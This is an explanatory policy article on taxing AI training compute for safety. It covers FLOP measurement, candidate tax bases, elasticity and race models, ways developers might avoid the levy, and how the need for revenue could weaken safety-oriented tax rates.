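# Taxing AI training compute for safety, and whether the need for revenue would weaken the tax

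## What is a compute levy, and why might its revenue be a problem?

A compute levy is a charge on the computing power, or "compute", that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. As a safety measure, it would make the largest training projects more expensive, and so slow or discourage the riskiest of them. It would also raise revenue, which would grow as training grew. Governments have taxed or sold tobacco, alcohol, opium and gambling while also trying to limit the harm these cause, and some came to rely on the revenue. How much that reliance weakened their efforts is evidence about whether a compute levy would keep restraining AI training.

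### Training compute and its appeal to regulators

Developers train a modern AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly correcting those numbers until the output improves. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, which companies often price per token, a small piece of text such as a word or part of one. Training and inference both take compute, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of limits on training compute, distinguishes FLOP, the total number of calculations in a training run, from FLOPS, the hardware's speed in calculations per second. A levy on training compute would charge for the total, so a developer could not cut the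 bill by running slower chips for longer.

A short formula approximates the count for language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use it in this form:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act brings a model under closer scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the EU threshold alongside the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a former US executive order. California's 2025 law, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

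Regulators settled on compute largely because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Once data and algorithms are published, they can be copied with almost no effort. A chip can do only one job at a time, and whoever holds it can exclude other users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case and adds that large clusters are hard to hide, since they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw up to dozens of megawatts. It also notes that officials can count chips and look up their specifications, and that a handful of firms dominate the supply chain. A tax office would have very few payers to monitor. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Even fewer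 companies can train at the frontier, and they do so only once or twice a year, according to the estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Compute also tracks capability, at least among the leading models. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated that training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Across all 809 models, however, it explains only 32% of the variation, and among major developers the compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell fifty-fold over the period. The data also end just as developers were turning to heavier reinforcement learning (further training by reward) and longer reasoning at inference. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in capabilities to about the same months, and *A Theory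 of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that policymakers who ignore inference compute risk underestimating a model's impact. Training compute is therefore a fair guide to who is pushing the frontier, but a much poorer guide to what a small or long-reasoning model can do.

The claim that compute is measurable also needs qualifying, because it is easy to count chips but harder to measure how someone used them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it reviews all rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Income tax also starts from self-reported figures, but an auditor can check those against payslips and bank records.

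It is also unclear which calculations count as training. Before the final run that produces a released model, a developer spends heavily on experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending for OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), and 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars and measure spending, so the shares of FLOP could differ. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A levy that used this definition would probably leave most research compute untaxed.

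### What a tax could fall on

An "AI tax" can apply at several stages between chip manufacturing and chatbot use, and most of them are some distance from training.

| Tax base | What the government charges for | Does it reach training? | What else it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buying or owning AI chips | Yes, indirectly | Inference and every other use of the chips |
| Data centres | Buying or using data-centre capacity | Yes, if it covers companies' own sites | Inference and, under a broad definition, ordinary cloud computing |
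| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours at data centres | Yes, indirectly | The same uses, most heavily where hardware is inefficient |
| Tokens | Use of a finished model | Almost not at all | Everyone who uses the model, for whatever purpose |
| Training FLOP | Calculations in a training run | Yes, directly | Little else, but only with an agreed definition and a reliable count |

A token tax is the clearest example of a tax that misses training. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Mellon University survey of possible tax designs, point out that it taxes the use of models but not the work that produces them. Some of its advocates don't consider this a defect. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on inference at the point of sale because they want to address AI's economic risks, and they treat dangerous capabilities as a separate problem.

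Taxing purchases of data-centre compute instead would cover training, except at companies that use their own data centres, so Faivre and Cen suggest also taxing internal use at a fixed amount per unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, while Google and Meta own vast amounts. A tax on purchases alone would therefore burden two of the leading developers and largely spare two others. A tax on electricity would cover both rented and owned hardware, since every data centre has a meter, but meter readings cannot be used to separate training runs from other uses, such as web searches.

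In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht also distinguishes between taxing the stock of equipment and taxing the flow of its use. A company owes an annual tax on its chips however it uses them, so once it owns the chips, the tax gives it no reason to prefer a small training run to a large one. A broad tax base also spreads the burden over many uses besides large training runs. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, and even at OpenAI, inference used about half of the compute in 2025. Final training runs made up roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's total that year, if their share of research spending stayed the same as in 2024.

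Only a charge on training FLOP directly targets training itself, and even sympathetic writers have doubts about it. Faivre and Cen accept that a tax near the point of production suits harms that arise simply from training a large model. But they call training-compute thresholds brittle and expect companies to restructure around any cutoff. For large-model risks they suggest taxes on excess profits instead, while conceding that such taxes put no price on any particular harmful act. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, oppose compute taxes in the near term, but leave room for a later tax on the resources AI systems accumulate if those systems come to operate as firms in their own right. They argue that taxing the infrastructure of AI now would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution, because it would slow the growth that has to pay for public services. This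 is a persuasive argument against taxing compute to raise money. It is weaker against a safety levy, which is meant to slow investment in the largest runs, although the lost growth would still be a real cost.

### Deterring harm, raising money, paying for oversight

A tax meant to reduce a harmful activity is called a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who made the argument for it in 1920. One of his examples was factory smoke. If a factory earns $5 from one more batch of goods, and the soot from that batch costs the neighbours $8 in cleaning, the factory still makes the batch because it doesn't pay the $8. A tax of $8 per batch would turn the $5 profit into a $3 loss, so the factory would stop making that batch. If the batch would earn $12, the factory would pay the tax and still make it, which is also the right result because the goods are worth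 more than the damage. The tax leads to the right result in both cases, but it raises money only when the factory keeps producing.

Nobody knows the equivalent of the $8 for AI. Faivre and Cen describe the expected harm from catastrophic risks as inherently speculative. Some critics reject the comparison with harmful goods. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* likens a tax meant to slow AI to an excise on a "vice" and argues that computing is not a vice.

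Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: correction, redistribution to people who bear AI's costs without sharing its gains, and paying for public oversight of the industry. A further motive is general revenue, to replace the payroll taxes that governments lose when software takes over jobs. Redistribution and general revenue both require a large, dependable sum every year. Deterring dangerous training runs doesn't require revenue, and a levy that stopped all such runs would collect nothing from them.

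Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center, that slowing AI and raising revenue "pull in opposite directions". A tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. Their reasoning is informal, and the size of the conflict depends on how strongly developers respond to price.

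Oversight falls between the two. Its cost is modest. Faivre and Cen report that the 2026 US budget gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, of which up to $10 million was for the federal centre that works on AI standards. They expect a tax on the sector to give such bodies steady funding. But the funding would be steady only while the sector's taxable activity was, and if an agency that depended on a compute levy persuaded companies to train less, its own budget would fall.

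Lawmakers have introduced bills to tax AI, and those in Virginia have already approved a tax on data-centre electricity. Most proposals aim to raise revenue or address job losses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and few target dangerous training.

### The fiscal stake

Suppose a levy were set at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would owe $100 million, more than the whole research appropriation just mentioned. The run itself would cost very roughly $120 million to $560 million, using the chip speeds, utilisation and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume for the main stage of training, so the levy would be heavy but not absurd. If a safety regulator studied the plans and forbade the run, the treasury would directly lose the $100 million levy, on top of any other taxes the project would have yielded.

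That sum is the government's fiscal stake, the money it gains when the taxed activity grows by one unit and loses when that activity shrinks by one. Any levy whose proceeds the government keeps creates this stake from the first dollar, and it means that successful safety policy costs the government money. The stake alone may do no harm, since finance ministries often lose small revenues without much fuss. The danger rises with revenue dependence, when public spending relies on a source that would be hard to replace. The most sympathetic uses of the money could be the most hazardous, because thousands of displaced workers relying on a levy-funded retraining scheme, for example, would suffer if training compute fell.

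A government's financial stake in the levy can also help safety. Unreported training runs reduce revenue, so a treasury that wants the money has a reason to find them, and tax offices have auditors and legal powers that new AI regulators lack. A government short of cash may also raise the rate. Whether the need for revenue strengthens or weakens the levy overall is an empirical question.

### Four forms of dilution

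Dilution is the weakening of a safety goal, and it can take four forms.

Lower rates are the most visible way to weaken a levy. A government can cut the rate openly, exempt favoured payers, or leave a fixed charge unchanged while inflation reduces its real value. A fixed charge per FLOP, however, would become heavier relative to hardware costs. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two to two and a half years, so the charge would about double relative to those costs in that time. Developers would ask for cuts, with some justification, and it would be difficult to say whether a cut that only kept pace with cheaper chips had weakened the levy.

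A legislature could weaken the safety rules that accompany the levy without changing its rate. It might raise the threshold for safety testing from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, or let a company begin a training run before outside experts have finished their review.

Lax enforcement weakens a tax without changing the law. Inspectors visit less often, penalties shrink, or officials accept figures they have reason to doubt. This form of weakening is the hardest to detect in historical records. It may also be the easiest to slip into with AI, because if developers report their own FLOP, a government only has to not pay for checks.

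Promotion is the most extreme case, because the state then works to increase the activity it claims to restrain, as state lotteries do when they advertise. For compute, this would mean offering cheap land, subsidised power or tax breaks for new training sites.

None of the four alone proves that revenue was the cause. The US tax code already offers investment incentives that benefit data centres, even though there is no federal compute levy. Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) propose removing these incentives in a white paper. Corporate lobbying may also be the cause, and Faivre and Cen cite evidence that it is associated with lower effective tax rates. A historical case is evidence that revenue was the cause only if officials had a fiscal stake at the time and there is some sign that it influenced them, such as a budget document, a change of policy that followed a change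 in revenue, or a comparable government that earned nothing and kept its policy in place.

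## Would a levy on training compute reduce the risk from AI?

The need for revenue can weaken a levy's effect on safety only if the levy would otherwise reduce risk. At the rate in the earlier example, $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a levy would probably make the largest training runs somewhat smaller, but at the current pace of growth developers would make up the difference within weeks or months. Whether the smaller runs would be safer depends on what companies cut when compute costs more, and on how closely the number of FLOP used in training corresponds to a model's danger.

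### What the levy adds to the bill

The hardware cost of a run is the number of chip-hours it needs multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip in early 2025, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Chips spend part of every run waiting for data or each other, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes they reach 40% of their rated speed. Each H100 therefore performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

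A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $139 million. The levy adds $100 million, or 72%, to that cost.

How far the developer then scales back depends on the elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, and *t* is the levy as a share of the original cost, then:

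new compute = old compute × (1 + t)^(−e)

With *t* at 0.72, an elasticity of 0.2 cuts compute by about 10%, and an elasticity of 1 cuts it by 42%.

Two dollars an hour is no longer a realistic price. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the transaction price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last row of the table assumes that a B200 does 2.25 times the work of an H100, which is close to Nvidia's own rating for 16-bit arithmetic.

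| Chip and hourly price | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Levy as a share of cost | Fall in compute at elasticity 0.2 | Fall in compute at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | $139 million | 72% | 10% | 42% |
| H100 at $2.74 | $190 million | 53% | 8% | 34% |
| B200 at $9.52 | $294 million | 34% | 6% | 25% |

A fixed charge should become larger relative to the price of computing as computing gets cheaper, but scarcity has pushed prices up in 2026. A B200 rents for about three and a half times as much as an H100 but does little more than twice the work. Companies that own their chips or signed long contracts probably pay less than these rental prices, so the levy would be larger relative to their costs than the last row shows.

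Training runs have also grown. Epoch AI put the largest known run in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The levy on a run that size would be almost $1 billion, on top of roughly $2.9 billion to rent the B200s. Under a flat rate, the percentages in the table stay the same as runs grow.

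Direct evidence on the elasticity is scarce. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which projects AI's power use, assumes values between 0.2 and 0.7 for AI computing as a whole. It takes them from studies of internet services and argues that compute is a small part of what an AI service is worth. That argument fits customers buying AI services better than developers planning training runs, for whom compute is a major expense. If the range did apply to training runs, the levy would shrink them by 6–19% at B200 prices.

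Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would make up for a 19% cut in about seven weeks, and even for the 42% cut in the top row in about four months. A fixed levy would cause this delay only once, because it would make training runs smaller without changing how fast they grow. To keep delaying developers, the government would have to keep raising the levy.

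### Would companies cut safety too?

A smaller run could still be more dangerous if the developer saved money on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this choice. Several companies race to develop a powerful AI system. Each buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), with these results:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

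safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

The constants A and B measure how productive the company is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ describes how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of the companies' total performance. Its safety *s* is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so a company with *s* = 9 avoids one nine times in ten. In the basic version, any company can cause the disaster, not just the winner. The winner gets a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one.

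Each company must therefore divide its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes it more likely that there is a prize to win but also benefits its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that, when the companies are identical, raising the price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

The reason is clearest when a company halves its spending on both safety and performance. Less safety compute makes the system more dangerous, but lower performance makes it easier to keep safe. If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Halving both kinds of spending then raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by 19% if θ is 1.5, and lowers them by 16% if θ is 0.5.

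Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. People who expect control to become much harder as systems grow more capable should expect θ to be high, and so favour more expensive compute. Jensen and colleagues cite a possible case for cheaper compute, from experiments in which language models became helpful and harmless at similar rates as they grew. The result also comes from a computer search for equilibria at selected parameter values, not a mathematical proof. The model assumes that companies choose once and cannot enter or leave the race.

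The model's price *r* applies to all compute, including compute for safety, whereas a levy on training would exempt most testing of finished models, which favours the levy. If only performance compute is charged, the same equations show that for two identical companies with α and β at 0.5, safety rises whenever θ is above zero. In practice, a levy would also fall on some safety work, because some of that work is itself training, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. A levy on released models would also miss many experiments that advance capability.

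In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look "especially promising". Jensen considers taxes or subsidies that depend on what a company does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, "probably much better".

The delay also has to be useful. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulator who can take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. Gan assumes progress rises with the square root of compute, so halving the compute for capability research slows progress by only 29%. The slowdown gives safety knowledge time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks of each level. In the baseline scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe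 from 75% to 51%. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

The 75% is an input to the model based on Gan's judgement, and the comparison depends on a company's mix of work. According to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to work other than serving paying customers. With those figures, capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute for safety. But a levy alone doesn't move compute into safety research. It only causes the delay, and companies decide how to use that time.

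### Arguments for taxing the largest runs

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued for a tax on training in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model. He was responding to a proposal to tax each request to a language model. He argued that a tax on requests would fall on ordinary, fairly safe uses and encourage developers to train the most powerful model possible, to get more value from each taxed request. A tax on training would fall where he sees the greatest danger. He would tax larger training runs at a higher rate per unit of compute, to give companies a reason to make do with smaller models.

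Mowshowitz also thinks a training tax would be easier to enforce, because there are fewer targets to watch and inspectors who miss a training run can still ask whether the developer paid the tax when the model is in use.

A "data tax" would work in much the same way. It would multiply a model's parameters by the amount of data used to train it and charge for the product above an exempt amount. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so this would in effect be a compute levy. If a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text owed $1 billion, a skin-cancer classifier with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents at the same rate, even without an exemption. A company that extended an existing model would owe the difference between the charges on the finished and starting versions, so it could not save money by splitting one large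 run into several small ones.

The legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel would instead tie tax to conduct. In their abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, they propose redirecting research tax credits towards AI safety, giving credits to buyers of safe AI, and imposing escalating penalties on companies that fail to comply. The penalties would fund public safety research. This is closer to the conditional payments that Jensen prefers, because a careful company and a careless one would owe different amounts for the same amount of training compute. But officials would have to judge what counts as safe, which is far harder than counting calculations.

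### Racing, moving abroad and other ways round

Companies racing each other may pay the levy and keep training. If final training runs still account for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute, as they did in 2024, a 34% surcharge on those runs would raise that spending by only about 3%.

However, companies in a race can still be sensitive to price. In Jensen and colleagues' equations the prize is fixed, so each company keeps spending the same amount on performance if the risk of disaster stays the same. When compute costs 72% more, that money buys 42% less of it, an elasticity of 1. All the companies cut their compute by the same proportion, so their chances of winning don't change.

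That reply assumes that companies can buy all the compute they want at the going price. Gan quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company in that position might pay a small levy and train as much as before. A larger levy would lead it to move chips from training to other work, including serving customers. Because the chips would still be in use, the levy would reduce risk only if that other work was less dangerous than training.

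Companies could also train abroad, since a training run can take place far from the model's users. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and building replacement sites takes time and a great deal of electricity. But Bogaart and colleagues also report that additions of new capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, about 60% of the chips that will be in use a year from now have not been installed yet, and their owners can still choose where to put them. Companies may also move chips illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

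A government could apply the levy to any model sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it. Developers who needed American or European customers would then have little reason to move their training abroad. The levy would not cover a foreign company that served only its home market, and the tax office would have to trust FLOP figures from data centres it could not inspect.

A levy that spares foreign rivals could also make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that when θ is high, a discount for the less productive racer lowers safety, because bringing the rivals closer together encourages them to cut corners. A levy that only the leader's government collects amounts to such a discount. High θ is also the condition under which raising the price of compute for everyone improves safety, so people who favor a levy because they think θ is high also have strong reason to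 want other countries to join it.

Developers could shift their effort to other ways of improving a model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and more general stage of training. On a scale of overall capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A levy on pretraining alone would miss that work, but a levy on every stage of training would cover it. Neither would tax the compute used to let a model reason longer at inference.

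The levy would also be small for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains some of the large model's ability with little compute of its own. Somebody still has to train the large model and pay the levy on it, so distillation weakens the levy's effect on followers more than on leaders. Mowshowitz expects those who avoid a training tax to do so "in ways that we are likely to prefer", because they would end up with smaller models.

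That was easier to accept when smaller models could do less. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A training levy does not raise the cost of using a model once it is public.

Finally, companies and officials might treat the payment as permission. A company that had paid $1 billion for a run could claim that it had met its obligations, even if the run was too dangerous to allow at any price. A carbon tax makes sense because many people emit carbon and each tonne does about the same harm. In AI, the first company to reach a dangerous capability adds far more risk than the tenth, but a flat levy would charge both the same rate per FLOP. Because so few companies are at the frontier, a government could instead require each to get approval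 for its largest runs.

This is a good reason not to rely on a levy alone, but a weaker reason to have no levy, since a government can forbid the most dangerous training runs and tax those it allows. The levy would then discourage projects that officials had wrongly judged safe. Such mistakes are a real possibility when neither officials nor developers know what a new model will be able to do. The law would have to state plainly that paying the levy does not give a developer the right to train a model.

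### When each FLOP buys more

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a fourfold to eightfold improvement each year, depending on the family of models and the method, though its 95% confidence intervals run from no improvement to tenfold. If the improvement were fourfold and the rate of the levy stayed the same, a developer that owed $100 million for training a model this year would owe $25 million for training an equally capable one next year. To keep the charge on that capability steady, a legislature would have to quadruple the rate every year.

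The levy would still discourage the largest training runs to the same degree, because the hardware cost of a given capability falls along with the levy on it, so the levy stays the same percentage of the cost. It would do less to deter the companies that follow, which can reach last year's dangerous capability with a much smaller run and a much smaller payment.

The speed of this erosion depends on scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, which means efficiency slightly less than doubled each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures a total gain of only 7.9-fold for models at around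 10¹⁵ FLOP, but estimates a 3,360-fold gain at the compute levels of 2023, mostly from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If many improvements work like this, small developers benefit less from them than the headline rates suggest, and a levy that kept runs small would also prevent some of the efficiency gains. Patel and Han's result is less encouraging for a levy, because better data accounted for most of the improvement in their experiments and a levy on FLOP doesn't tax better data.

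Newer evidence points to a sudden acceleration, though its cause is unclear. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reported how well 13 of the company's models predict unseen text from its own code. The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

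A levy on training compute would have taxed the drop in loss in full if it came from larger runs, but would have missed most of it if it came from better methods. The chart plots loss against release dates, so it cannot separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once, in which case the jump may not last. A comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* says that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research, and concludes that loss is a better guide for pacing than compute.

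Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, and many took considerably less, according to company statements quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The largest Claude models may have used more, as a reply to the post points out. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the tax on most of the 2026 Claude models would be $100 million or less, compared with nearly $1 billion for GPT-6 Astra. A levy that exempted runs up to 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would collect nothing on most of those Claude models.

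The levy could also speed up its own decline, because the more each FLOP costs, the more a company gains by finding ways to use fewer. Most of the research into those methods would go untaxed. Lorica reports that Anthropic has raised a similar concern about limits on pretraining, under which laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Unlike a smaller run, a better method is permanent, and other companies can copy it.

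Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development, and it captures these gains in efficiency. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which a FLOP count can include. A tax based on loss would also require every company to test its models on the same secret text, because a developer that knew the text could train on it to manipulate the progress it was taxed on.

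## When do deterring harm and raising money call for different tax rates?

The rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP in the earlier example was only a convenient number. A government setting a real rate would want to know how much harm the tax prevents, and its finance ministry would want to know how much money it raises. Up to a point, a higher rate does more of both. Past that point, a higher rate still reduces harm but raises less money, so the government has to choose between the two goals.

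### A simple model

The numbers in this model are for illustration and do not describe the real market for compute. Suppose developers would use 100 units of training compute a year without a tax, and give up one unit for each dollar of tax per unit:

C = 100 − t

Developers use C units of compute and pay a tax of *t* dollars on each. They give up the least valuable units first, so the unit they drop when the tax reaches $40 was worth $40 to them after hardware costs. Each unit does *h* dollars of harm to other people. The government values a dollar of revenue at 1 + μ dollars, where μ (mu) is the extra value it places on a dollar being in the treasury rather than with a company. It might value revenue more highly because its alternative is a tax that discourages work, or because it has no other way to pay for a programme.

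Now suppose the government raises the tax by a dollar. Developers drop one unit, which was worth *t* to them and did *h* of harm, so society gains *h* − *t*. The treasury collects an extra dollar on each of the remaining 100 − *t* units but loses the *t* dollars it used to collect on the dropped one, so revenue changes by 100 − 2*t*. The government keeps raising the tax until these effects cancel out:

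(h − t) + μ(100 − 2t) = 0

Its preferred rate is therefore:

t = (h + 100μ) / (1 + 2μ)

If a government places no extra value on revenue, μ is zero and the tax is *h*. This is Pigou's rule that the tax should equal the harm from one more unit. As μ grows, the harm has less effect on the rate, which approaches 50. Raising the rate beyond 50 brings in less money, so 50 is the revenue-maximising rate. At that rate, the tax raises 50 × 50, or $2,500.

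For any μ in between, the preferred rate lies between *h* and 50. If μ is 0.5, so that the government values a dollar of revenue at $1.50, the rate is exactly halfway.

| Harm per unit | Rate if revenue has no extra value | Units still used | Revenue | Rate if μ = 0.5 | Units still used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | 70 | $2,100 | $40 | 60 | $2,400 |
| $80 | $80 | 20 | $1,600 | $65 | 35 | $2,275 |
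| $120 | $100 or more | 0 | $0 | $85 | 15 | $1,275 |

If each unit of compute does $30 of harm, a government that also wants revenue taxes it at $40 instead of $30, and developers use ten fewer units. If each unit does $80 of harm, wanting revenue leads the government to lower the tax from $80 to $65, and developers use 35 units instead of 20.

The conflict is most serious when the harm is $120 a unit. No unit is worth more than $100 to a developer, so every unit does more harm than good, and a government that ignored revenue would end the activity. A government that values revenue charges $85 a unit and lets 15 units continue. Those units are worth about $1,388 to developers and do $1,800 of harm, so society loses about $412. But the government also counts half of the $1,275 it collects, or about $638, as a bonus, so it sees an apparent gain. With μ at 0.5, it would end the activity only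 if the harm reached $150 a unit.

### Where revenue peaks

In August 2026, Gordon and Patel assessed the main proposals for taxing AI, arguing that the goals of slowing AI and raising money conflict. The base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient, and the cost of a token tax can spread through the economy as companies use AI to make other things. A tax on true windfall profits would not reduce the underlying investment, so it could raise money without slowing AI, but Gordon and Patel consider such profits hard to capture and think real revenue may be years away.

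In the illustration, taxes of $10 and $90 per unit both raise $900, but the lower tax leaves 90 units in use and the higher one leaves ten. A treasury interested only in this year's receipts would have no reason to prefer either, though they are completely different safety policies. The conflict Gordon and Patel describe is therefore real over the range of rates as a whole, but it doesn't arise at every step, because going from $10 to $40 reduces use and raises more money.

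Whether a compute levy would be below the rate that raises the most revenue depends on the elasticity of demand. Under the earlier formula, which assumes the same elasticity at every price, revenue never peaks if the elasticity is 1 or less. If it is 2, revenue peaks when the levy equals the cost of the hardware, which would be about $3 per 10¹⁸ FLOP at late-2026 rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chips. A levy of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be below the peak, so both the finance ministry and the safety regulator would have reason to support an increase.

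Revenue could peak at a much lower tax rate in a country that acts alone, because its developers can train elsewhere. If that raised the elasticity to 5, revenue would peak at a tax of a quarter of the hardware cost, or about 74 cents. The treasury would then want to cut the $1 rate. A high tax would also do less for safety if companies moved abroad to avoid it, so a cut could sometimes make sense for safety as well as revenue.

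### Catastrophic risk

The model is hardest to apply when the potential harm is greatest, because people's estimates of *h* differ far more than the values in the table do. Suppose a unit of training does $20 of harm if fears of catastrophe are mistaken and $1,000 if they are justified. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the fears are justified expects about $30 of harm per unit and should want a moderate tax. Someone who puts the chance at 10% expects $118 and should want the training to stop.

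A government with a μ of 0.5 would charge about $40 on the first estimate and $84 on the second. People who think the risk is small therefore have reason to expect the revenue motive to push the tax higher than they would like, while people who think the risk is large have reason to expect that motive to keep dangerous training going. Both could be reasoning correctly from their own estimates. The revenue motive also makes the government respond less to evidence of greater harm, since each extra dollar of estimated harm raises its preferred rate by only 50 cents.

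The need for revenue may also influence the government's estimate. In the model, officials know *h* when they choose a rate. In practice, they would have to choose between estimates such as 1% and 10% with little evidence to rule out either, and the lower one would protect the budget. This could weaken the levy even if nobody consciously traded safety for money.

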